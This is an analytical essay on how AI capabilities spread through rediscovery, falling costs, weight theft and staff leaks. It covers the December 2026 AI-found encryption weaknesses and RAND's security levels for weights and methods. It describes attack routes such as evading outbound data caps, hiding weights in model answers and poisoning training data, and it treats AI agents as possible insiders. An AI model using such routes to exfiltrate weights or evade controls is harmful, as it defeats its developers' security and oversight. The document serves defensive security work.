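MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". People could build them again, but the work would be closer to reinvention than copying. The United States later faced a smaller version of this problem when it tried to resume making Fogbank, a classified material used in some warheads. According to an account in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2009), the new batches did not work properly until staff discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity, which the first makers could not have recorded because they did not know it mattered.

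One weakness of interviews with designers as evidence is that people who have spent their careers on a craft tend to think it hard to replace. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that tacit knowledge matters less once people can buy machines that have it built in. For example, a commercial program can now do calculations that a physicist in 1945 had to work through by hand.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that espionage alone is not enough to copy a complex weapon. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships within a few years, using skills that its civilian industry already had. When China tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, it had far more information about its rival and the help of extensive cyber espionage. China's J-20 nevertheless entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22,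 and early models flew with Russian engines because Chinese ones were not good enough. Gilli and Gilli explain the difference by complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts, made to such fine tolerances, that drawings are now of limited use to an imitator, who still needs laboratories, suppliers and engineers who have learned from their own failures.

The two bodies of evidence measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Kemp counts countries that reached a level of centrifuge performance first achieved decades earlier. Gilli and Gilli ask whether China had matched the world's best aircraft, which the Americans kept improving. Toner's distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets applies here. A country can stay behind at the frontier for decades and still acquire, one after another, every capability the leader had when the race began.

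### How far behind AI developers follow

AI methods resemble public-key cryptography more than they resemble a jet engine. Many can be described in a few pages, thousands of researchers with the same training are looking for them, and a team can test a small version within days. Newcomers can also get much of the tacit knowledge from free software libraries and from open-weight models they can examine. Training a frontier model is more like building a fighter. Engineers have to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, which they learn to do from failed runs. This suggests that an idea should spread quickly, but that fewer organisations will be able to use it at full scale.

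OpenAI's o1 is a useful example because the company announced the result but hid most of the method. It released a preview in September 2024. The model reasoned at length before answering, and OpenAI showed users only a summary of that reasoning. But the company did reveal that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with more time to think. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after the o1 preview and released the finished version, DeepSeek-R1, with open weights on 20 January 2025. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the full o1.

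DeepSeek also published its method, which was simple enough for many other groups to repeat. It gave a base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct ones, and the model developed long chains of reasoning without anyone writing examples of them. R1 came about four months after the o1 preview, and 14 months after journalists reported on an internal OpenAI reasoning project in November 2023. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, so R1 may not be a pure case of rediscovery.

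For a wider view, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. It uses its Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. The index assumes that a model m scores on benchmark b according to

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b how sharply scores rise around that difficulty, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Fitting this to many results at once gives every model a value of C, even if two models never took the same test. Epoch can then compare the date on which some model first reached a given value with the date on which an open-weight model did. The average lag was about three months in October 2025, and about four in May 2026. In 2024 Epoch had used individual benchmarks instead and found lags of between 5 and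 22 months, so the gap has probably narrowed since then, though the change of method accounts for some of the difference.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave a longer lag of 4 to 7 months. This figure covers only cyber tasks, so it is of little help on biology. For hacking, it is more useful than an average over many benchmarks, which can hide a weakness in the skill that matters.

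All these figures start from the day a developer released a model. The developer may have had the model for months by then, so the time since someone first reached the capability may be longer than the published lag. On the other hand, another closed laboratory may match the leader sooner than open-weight developers do, and a count of open-weight models will miss it. Some developers tune their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which makes the models look closer to the frontier than they are in use.

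The lags also combine rediscovery with every other route by which a capability spreads. An open-weight developer may have used published papers, hired people from a rival, or trained on a rival's outputs. If a capability takes four months to spread by all of these routes, unaided rediscovery must on average take at least as long, and might take much longer. The lags are best read as the delay under present arrangements, which include selling access to the model to almost anyone.

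### What falling costs do to a secret

How fast falling training costs wear away a secret depends on the yearly gain in efficiency. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it has fallen by a factor of gᵗ. The time for it to fall a hundredfold is

t = ln 100 / ln g

The halving time of about eight months, or roughly a threefold gain a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024). Their later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch's index, suggests a gain closer to sixfold. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked at how much compute later models needed to match the scores of earlier ones.

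| Yearly gain in efficiency | Whose estimate | Time until 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | Scher | 1.1 years |

A training run that costs $300 million today would cost $3 million after 4.2 years. A few companies and governments can afford the first sum, while a great many organisations can afford the second. If chips also become cheaper, so that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, the threefold yearly gain becomes 3.9-fold and the wait falls to 3.4 years.

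None of these rates is well established. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, and that range alone puts the wait for a hundredfold saving anywhere from 2.8 to 7.8 years. Scher's figure depends heavily on which models and which benchmark he compares, and he presents it as a possibility to take seriously. Some of the small models in such a comparison also learned from the outputs of larger ones, which makes them cheap to train. A developer without a stronger model to imitate could not count on the same saving.

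Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They switched off individual innovations in small models to measure each one's contribution. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, against the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' earlier work implies for 2012 to 2023. Most of the missing gain appeared only at large scale, above all from the change to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs increases with model size. If they are right, someone with a modest budget has gained much less from a decade of progress than the 22,000-fold figure suggests.

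Secrecy can also slow the rate at which followers' costs fall, because a follower benefits from a better training method only after learning of it or finding it independently. If leading developers stopped publishing and this cut followers' yearly efficiency gain from threefold to twofold, the time until a capability became 100 times cheaper for them would rise from 4.2 years to 6.6. The price of a single training run also leaves out most of the cost of discovery. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work rather than on the final training runs of the models it released. A follower who knows the resulting methods can skip many of those experiments, including the failed ones that it would otherwise have to fund itself.

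This is a reason to guard methods even if they will eventually become known. Guarding them helps little once somebody has published the means to build a capability, because a hobbyist then needs no new ideas and can wait for the price to fall.

### The encryption discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had privately told the US government of discoveries that weaken some of the encryption in use. It urged operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to resist quantum computers. The agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics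 while testing unreleased models. They described no immediate threat to the public.

The two companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they have restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore know roughly what kind of result was found, and that at least two groups found one within "recent months". They do not know whether both groups found the same weakness, or how much time separated the discoveries. If both found the same weakness, they did so independently and within a very short time of each other. But both are frontier companies with similar models and staff, so their case would be weaker evidence of how soon a group with weaker models could do the same.

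Anthropic had published a different result on 30 November. Its unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind lattice-based encryption, on which two of the main post-quantum standards rely. The attack is impractical because the machine it requires would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, researchers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official confirmed the NSA's warning concerned another discovery.

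Even the harmless result was hard to keep secret until publication. Anthropic shared drafts with outside cryptographers, and word spread among researchers after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. By 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was writing that the laboratories were almost certainly holding back cryptographic "bombshells". *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a day-by-day account by thezvi, reports that on 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a scrambled form of a text that cannot be reversed, but anyone can guess titles, hash each guess and look for a match. Somebody had found the title by 7:10 the next morning.

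The withheld discovery has drawn the same kind of attention, with people looking for clues in what defenders did. The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, but kept the lattice-based standards and allowed larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Google and Mozilla then announced that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), Google's Chrome browser plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on 3 December that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than previously thought.

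By 5 December the rumour had a formula. Breaking an elliptic-curve key of N bits should take about 2^(N/2) steps. The speculation that Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passes on is that a new algorithm needs only about 2^(N/3). For a 256-bit key this would mean

2¹²⁸ → 2⁸⁵, or about 7 trillion times less work

Cook estimates that such an attack would use between $10 million and $1 billion of energy. That is far too much for stealing from an ordinary bank account, but some governments would pay it for the right key. He also relays speculation that the NSA has known of the attack for a decade, which would explain why it has long recommended 384-bit keys. Under the attack, an N-bit key gives N/3 bits of security, so a 384-bit key gives the 128 bits that people had expected from a 256-bit key.

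Nobody has confirmed any of this. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken, and that the agency had not approved any of them for national security systems. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, cited by int08h, notes that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list ten years ago, so its absence now is weak evidence of a new break. If the rumour is wrong, it may have led rivals to look in the wrong place.

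If it is right, though, outsiders used three days of public hints to narrow "encryption is broken" down to a particular family of systems and a particular speed-up. The government probably could not have avoided this, because companies cannot replace a weak method without telling many engineers which one to replace.

Would that help somebody find the attack? A rival deciding whether to search has to weigh the cost C against the chance of success:

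search if p × q × V > C

Here p is the chance that an attack exists, q is the chance of finding it if it does, and V is what it would be worth. If a rival had put p at 5% and q at 30%, their search would have had a 1.5% chance of succeeding. If they believe an announcement that the attack exists, p rises to nearly 1 and the chance of success rises to about 30%, twenty times higher. They are also more likely to keep trying after a failed search, because they no longer have reason to take the failure as a sign that no attack exists.

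The invention of public-key cryptography gives some support to this reasoning. In November 1976, Diffie and Hellman published a description of the kind of function they wanted for encryption but did not yet have. The MIT team had found one by the following April. But a good description was not enough on its own. GCHQ staff had known what Ellis wanted for more than three years before Cocks, who happened to know number theory, heard about it.

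AI may make the hint more valuable, since a rival can set thousands of copies of a model to work on a problem and mostly needs to know which problem is worth the money. A list of topics is useful even without results. The news site The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. According to int08h, the report named the fields, including integer factorisation and discrete logarithms. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a version of the discrete logarithm problem.

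The announcement may have made less difference. Intelligence agencies have been trying to break these systems for decades without needing encouragement, and standard cryptography textbooks cover the fields on OpenAI's list. An agency with models as good as the unreleased ones at Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have used them to look for attacks on encryption already. One without such models may learn that an attack exists and still be unable to find it. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American laboratories are not the only ones. They cite Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) for the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an interest in that view because it supports continuing the research, but the history of public-key cryptography also supports it. CBS News'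 *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises a danger besides rediscovery, that someone will steal the algorithms from the laboratories.

The announcement was worth making only if defenders can move their systems before rivals make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving theirs in the first half of 2027. An executive order of June 2026 gave the federal government deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for its most important systems and 2035 for the rest, as Matishak and Martin report. If rivals reach this discovery after a lag similar to the few months that Epoch AI and AISI have measured for AI models, the companies will finish only just in time and the government will be years late.

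It may be difficult to tell whether others have found the attack. If an academic finds it, the publication date will give the lag, but an intelligence agency will keep its discovery secret, as GCHQ did. Years without a public rediscovery therefore would not prove that the secret had held. Some of the damage does not depend on the lag. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they have the means, and upgrading encryption later cannot protect messages recorded in 2026.

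## How well can an AI developer protect its model weights?

A rival who cannot reproduce a model can try to steal its weights. Most plans for protecting them build on RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts attackers into five classes and describes the security needed against each.

### Attackers and levels

RAND classifies attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time and money behind a single operation. The table condenses the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them. The budgets are upper limits.

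| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 |
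| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

Besides having more money, attackers in the top two classes can use a state's powers, such as intercepting communications or giving their agents legal cover. OC5 teams also have methods years ahead of anything public. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a developer could face one without being any government's top priority.

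RAND's OC3 class includes both crime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled researchers. A researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but already has authorized access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes about the same investment.

SL1 is roughly what a company gets from a modern cloud provider and ordinary precautions such as two-factor login. SL2 applies the industry's best practice everywhere but does not address insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 adds protections against them. From SL4 on, hardware rather than software enforces the most important rules. SL5 also completely isolates any copy of the weights that is not serving users. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

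### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less well-guarded copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. In the other four, attackers intercept signals from cables or equipment's radio emissions, gain physical access, tamper with suppliers' products, or recruit, blackmail or plant staff.

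Some of these methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Hackers broke into the password company LastPass by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. At the other extreme, RAND's list includes a military takeover. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against them.

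RAND's feasibility ratings are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The interviewees estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation of each class would be to carry out each attack against an average technology company with SL1 security. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores therefore only approximate the centre of the interviewees' opinions. RAND removed any claim that known cases contradicted.

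In one example from RAND's (2024) summary of the study, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These odds are for one team attempting one step. A complete theft usually needs several steps, which makes it less likely, but attackers can also try repeatedly. If ten teams each had a 20% chance and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

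The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers but disagreed much more about states, physical intrusion and espionage. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels, which matter most to a government worried about foreign intelligence services, have the weakest support.

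### What each defence stops

Limiting the number of copies makes it less likely that a thief will find a forgotten one that is poorly guarded. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops. At SL3, they stay in a small number of central locations, and researchers cannot make extra copies for convenience. AI researchers do make mistakes with sensitive data. In 2023, the press reported that Microsoft researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

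Limiting access reduces the number of people a spy could recruit or impersonate. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some experts insisted on a total in the low tens, while others thought cuts of that size were unnecessary or unworkable.

Everyone else uses the model through a narrow interface that accepts and returns text. Interfaces for researchers need careful design, because even a function that returns one chosen weight would let a user read out the whole file by calling it repeatedly. Much existing software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights, so it does not meet the SL3 benchmark.

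Two-person rules protect against a dishonest employee acting alone and an outsider who has taken over one account. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and making a full copy of the weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive. The rule fails if the two people collude, or if engineers keep an emergency command that skips the second approval.

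Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. In confidential computing, the chip does this inside a sealed area, using a key that never leaves it. A hacker or cloud administrator who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the most promising next step, though in 2024 the technology was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips. It still had gaps in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a separate processor for part of the protection. Commercial designs also assumed that the attacker had no physical access to the chip.

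An isolated network has no connection to the outside, so a hacker abroad cannot log in to it. The attacker needs an insider, a tampered product or a way into the building. States have breached isolated networks before. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, got into the country's nuclear facilities through hacked suppliers.

### Slowing the file down

A cap on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the weights. If the file holds S gigabytes and the connection lets out r gigabytes a day, copying it takes

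t = S / r

If a developer caps outbound data at 10 GB a day, a 1 TB (1,000 GB) file of weights takes 100 days to steal, which gives the security team time to notice. But a thief may not need the whole file. Models often work nearly as well with 4 bits per weight as with 16, which would cut the file to 250 GB and the theft to 25 days. In many designs, different parts of the model handle different inputs, so even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. RAND advises developers to assume that a tenth of the file or less would be useful to a thief.

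RAND suggests caps far stricter than 10 GB a day. One option at SL3 limits output to about 1% of the weights a year, and at SL4 RAND suggests about 5% for all outgoing connections combined.

| Cap on a 1 TB model | Time to copy all of it | Time to copy a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 10 days |
| 5% a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% a year | 100 years | 10 years |

Personal quotas need an overall cap as well, because a thief who controls several accounts can combine their quotas. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might have 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. A thief using one account would need 83 years to take a 1 TB file. With all 50 accounts, the thief would need 20 months, or two months for a tenth of the file.

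Caps on outgoing data are also hard to combine with selling access to a model. For example, a service that generated 100 billion words a day would send out about 600 GB of text each day, while a cap set at 5% of a 1 TB model would allow only 50 GB for the whole year. A thief who controlled the servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. The experts argued heatedly over caps. Some considered them extremely useful, with almost no side effects, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

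RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a data center for running models, with links that can physically carry data in only one direction. Developers could build it with proven technology, but its fixed software and limited connections suit it to national security work, emergency services and pilot projects rather than an ordinary commercial service.

RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each designed to hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had an even chance of beating each layer, the chance of beating all of them would be 25% at SL3, 6% at SL4 and 0.4% at SL5. This assumes that the layers have separate weaknesses and that the attacker has to get through every one. But an administrator with rights over several layers could switch them off together, and an attacker could avoid all eight by stealing a badly guarded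 copy of the weights.

### Preparing for the strongest attackers

Reaching SL5 takes years of preparation, and the *SL5 Standard* is a first attempt to specify what developers would have to start now. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, whose technical side has about 100 members from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it.

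The March 2026 text is a preliminary draft that adds requirements to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. The requirements fall into ten families, ranging from access control to supply chains. Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a company might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so it could afford to cut the model off from the internet.

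The draft places development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in "enclaves" on that network, each in a single building, where only tested and digitally signed code may run. Researchers can still try out new code quickly elsewhere on the network. The hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks. This might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, or at least make such training very different from present practice. The drafters have not decided whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to relax this rule.

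The buildings follow American standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Electronic equipment gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the draft also calls for shielded rooms, and for shielded racks around the machines that handle the weights. The racks must reduce the power of these signals ten-billion-fold (100 decibels). A developer could not easily add all this to a data centre that is already running.

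Developers have to plan even further ahead for chips. Features such as memory that the rest of the computer cannot read have to be in the design before the manufacturer begins production, so a developer who asks for them once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation.

Vetting staff also takes time. The draft sorts jobs into five tiers by how close they come to the weights. All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and those in the top two tiers are also interviewed, along with their references. Companies would repeat the screening every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because private employers can consult only the sources the law allows, and they suggest that governments may have to help. Government vetting can fail too, as it did when the British government vouched for the atomic spy Klaus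 Fuchs.

The draft also counts AI models as possible insiders, and vetting cannot address the risk from AI agents working inside a laboratory.

### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. According to a Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah, the Financial Times based this on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and also cited security assessments that warned of potentially catastrophic misuse. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company replied immediately.

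If the report is right, the two companies could probably keep out most criminals, and perhaps most dishonest employees, but not a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency. It is hard to be more precise because RAND offered its levels as guidance, not as a complete standard, and no official body awards them. Two assessors could therefore reasonably disagree about the same company. A single grade also hides differences within a company, whose weights may be safer during training than on the servers that handle customer requests. A later RAND study lists compliance verification as one of four foundations of an effective system of security rules, but the reported grades don't come from such a system.

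The summary in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Hindustan Times, 2026) emphasises weakness against states. This is unsurprising, since RAND had already said that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It is more informative that security seems to have improved so little since May 2024, when RAND named seven measures that AI laboratories could adopt within a year and said that none was yet in wide use. Six of them, including central storage, fewer authorised people and outside testing, belong to SL3 or below. A company that had adopted those six and little else would have roughly the level of security that the Financial Times attributes to OpenAI and Anthropic two and a half years later.

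OpenAI and Anthropic both know what the higher security levels involve. The SL5 Task Force thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, for contributing to its draft, though they may not endorse all of it. The strongest measures would also slow both companies' research, which gives each a reason to delay adopting them.

Government standards for AI data centres are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took comments on a draft until 25 September 2026, and the law firm Wiley expects in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the final version may be included in federal contracts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals, except for classified work. Monitoring tools made for office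 networks may also be unable to keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, arguing that AI will make weaker attackers more dangerous too.

### What the record of theft can tell

The International AI Safety Report identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and the Fireworks AI breach of November 2026 exposed only incomplete weights. However, RAND counts one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Whether these leaks count as theft depends on the definition. In both cases the developer had already given the weights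 to outsiders, so better security on its own servers would not have prevented the leak.

Both leaks became known because somebody posted the weights online, but a spy would keep stolen weights secret. The owner may never notice the copying, and if it does, it has commercial reasons not to disclose it. RAND reports that most intrusions by persistent, skilled attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

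How much the lack of known cases should reassure anyone depends on the chance d that the public would hear of a theft. If p is the probability one gave to a theft before looking at the record, then after finding no report it becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that we start with a 30% probability that a frontier model's weights have been stolen. If the public would hear of nine in ten such thefts, the absence of any report lowers that probability to about 4%. If the public would hear of only two in ten, it falls only to about 26%. Criminals who sell or publish what they steal are closer to the first case, and intelligence agencies are closer to the second. The absence of reported thefts is therefore fair evidence that criminals have not taken and spread a frontier model's weights, but very weak evidence that states have not stolen them.

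It is also weak evidence that the defences work, because thieves may have had little reason to test them. When an open-weight model of similar ability appears within a few months, a costly break-in gives the thief only a short lead. Thieves have more reason to try when a developer withholds its best model from the public, since theft may then be the quickest way to get it.

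## Can know-how be kept from leaving with people?

A developer that guards its weights well can still lose the methods it used to make them. Caps on outgoing data slow the theft of a weights file, but they don't protect methods, which take up far less data. A cap strict enough to make copying a 1 TB model take a century still lets out about 320 bytes a second, enough to send a 500-character description of a training trick in under two seconds or 30,000 lines of code in about an hour.

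Size is one of four properties that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to judge how exposed an algorithmic insight is. The second is access, meaning how many people need the insight to do their jobs. A method is safest when only its inventors know it, but engineers have to learn it to build it into the next model. The third is the medium in which the insight is recorded, since a thief may need only the code, or only the slides that explained it to managers. The fourth is observability, meaning whether people can detect the insight in the finished product. Some tricks leave no trace there, but anyone who used an early reasoning model could see that it reasoned at length before answering.

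How much a rival wants an insight depends partly on whether it works on many kinds of model and how long it will stay useful. Some insights give their owner a lead of only weeks, which may not justify years of strict security.

### What worried the experts

RAND's study, published in July 2026, rests on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten sent in answers. The researchers also held eight interviews. The experts answered yes or no to whether each method of attack was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the strongest states. RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, so a high score means that most of the experts thought an attack could be done, not that it would usually succeed. Most of the experts worked in security and only one listed AI research as a specialty, so the group was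 better placed to judge how spies work than how tight restrictions would affect a research team.

The study lists 44 methods of attack. RAND took 38 of them from its earlier work on weights and added six:

- questioning staff in seemingly innocent conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation
- learning from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
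- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later gives secrets away

Five of the six depend on people who talk or can be watched or overheard. This fits the experts' main worry about spies who recruit, deceive or befriend staff, and employees who let things slip by accident. AI researchers are easy targets for elicitation because they expect to discuss technical work at conferences and may not know which details are secret. OpenAI warns its staff about elicitation. In one of its training scenarios, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. The company also tells staff to wipe whiteboards and to leave clothing with its logo at the office.

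The experts thought even a hobbyist could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems. These attacks work because the defender has been careless, so better habits would help against them without expensive equipment.

### Five levels of protection

RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to stop the matching class of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and from the corresponding security level for model weights.

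| Level | Who can see a sensitive method | What changes in daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Any employee who can log in | Very little |
| ISL2 | Teams that need it, as managers see fit | Security training, approved channels for sensitive messages, exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Listed members of a formal compartment | No personal devices or removable drives, limits on copying and screen capture, software that looks for unusual behaviour |
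| ISL4 | Compartment members, with two-person approval for the most sensitive material | Rules for foreign travel, review of publications and social media, reporting of relationships, searches on leaving secure rooms |
| ISL5 | Cleared staff, each working in a single top compartment | No remote work on protected methods, travel bans for some staff, possibly living on site |

Compartmentalisation begins at ISL2, where managers share sensitive work only with the people who need it, but no software enforces this. At ISL3 each compartment has a codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement, and the company's systems block everyone else. At ISL4 each compartment also has separate encryption keys, so a hacker who takes over every server in one compartment still cannot read another's files. At ISL5 the compartments occupy separate secure buildings and use equipment from different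 suppliers.

This limits the damage from a leak more than it reduces the number of leaks. Suppose that 2,000 researchers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking what they know. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If everyone can read everything, a single leaker may give away all the company's methods. If the company divides its staff into 20 compartments of 100 people, it should still expect about two leaks a year, but each will expose only one compartment. This calculation overstates the benefit of compartmentalisation, because the people who combine the results into a working model will know most of the methods. Klaus Fuchs similarly knew most of the bomb's secrets because his work required them.

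Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare ISL3 to what defence contractors already do. The next two levels would change how staff work. ISL4 allows remote work only from approved, fixed locations, and it requires staff to take holidays so that irregularities can surface while they are away. Security staff may also give each person different false details to find out who leaks. At ISL5 the company would admit only people with, for example, American security clearances, and would not routinely share protected methods with foreign staff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ many foreign nationals, according to Mint, and China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, so a laboratory that adopted this rule would have to shut out some of the people who know its methods best.

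The experts agreed on the basic measures and the need for compartments, but disagreed about physical protection. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding were worth the money, while most with an intelligence background thought them essential for defending against states.

### One technique in many places

A team might find that it can halve the compute for a training run by feeding the model its data in a certain order. At ISL3, only members of the compartment can open the repository that holds the sorting code, and tags on the files restrict where anyone can save them. At ISL4, the operating system also marks whatever people derive from those files, so an engineer who pastes part of the code into a new document cannot save that document to an unapproved location.

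When the team writes a report on its experiments, ISL3 requires a sensitivity label and a watermark. At ISL4, each reader's copy has its own hidden mark, so the company can trace a leaked page to one person. If the AI coding assistant can search all the company's code, it may suggest the secret ordering to an unauthorized engineer who asks for help with a related problem. Restricting access to the repository achieves little unless the assistant has the same restrictions as the person using it.

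When two members of the team discuss the method in a meeting room, soundproofing and a ban on outside devices protect the conversation at ISL4, and ISL5 forbids them to continue it over dinner. But the company cannot make them forget the method, though training, confidentiality agreements and travel rules may influence what they say about it and to whom.

Other teams also need some of the information. For example, a colleague who selects training data may have to know how well the trick works on different kinds of text. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow a similar request through all the levels. At ISL1 she reads the full recipe. At ISL2 her manager asks for a summary. At ISL3 a member of the compartment writes one that leaves out the method, and software logs the transfer. At ISL4 two people must approve it. At ISL5 she does not know who works in the other compartment, and staff bring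 her the summary on a removable drive after a security officer has checked it.

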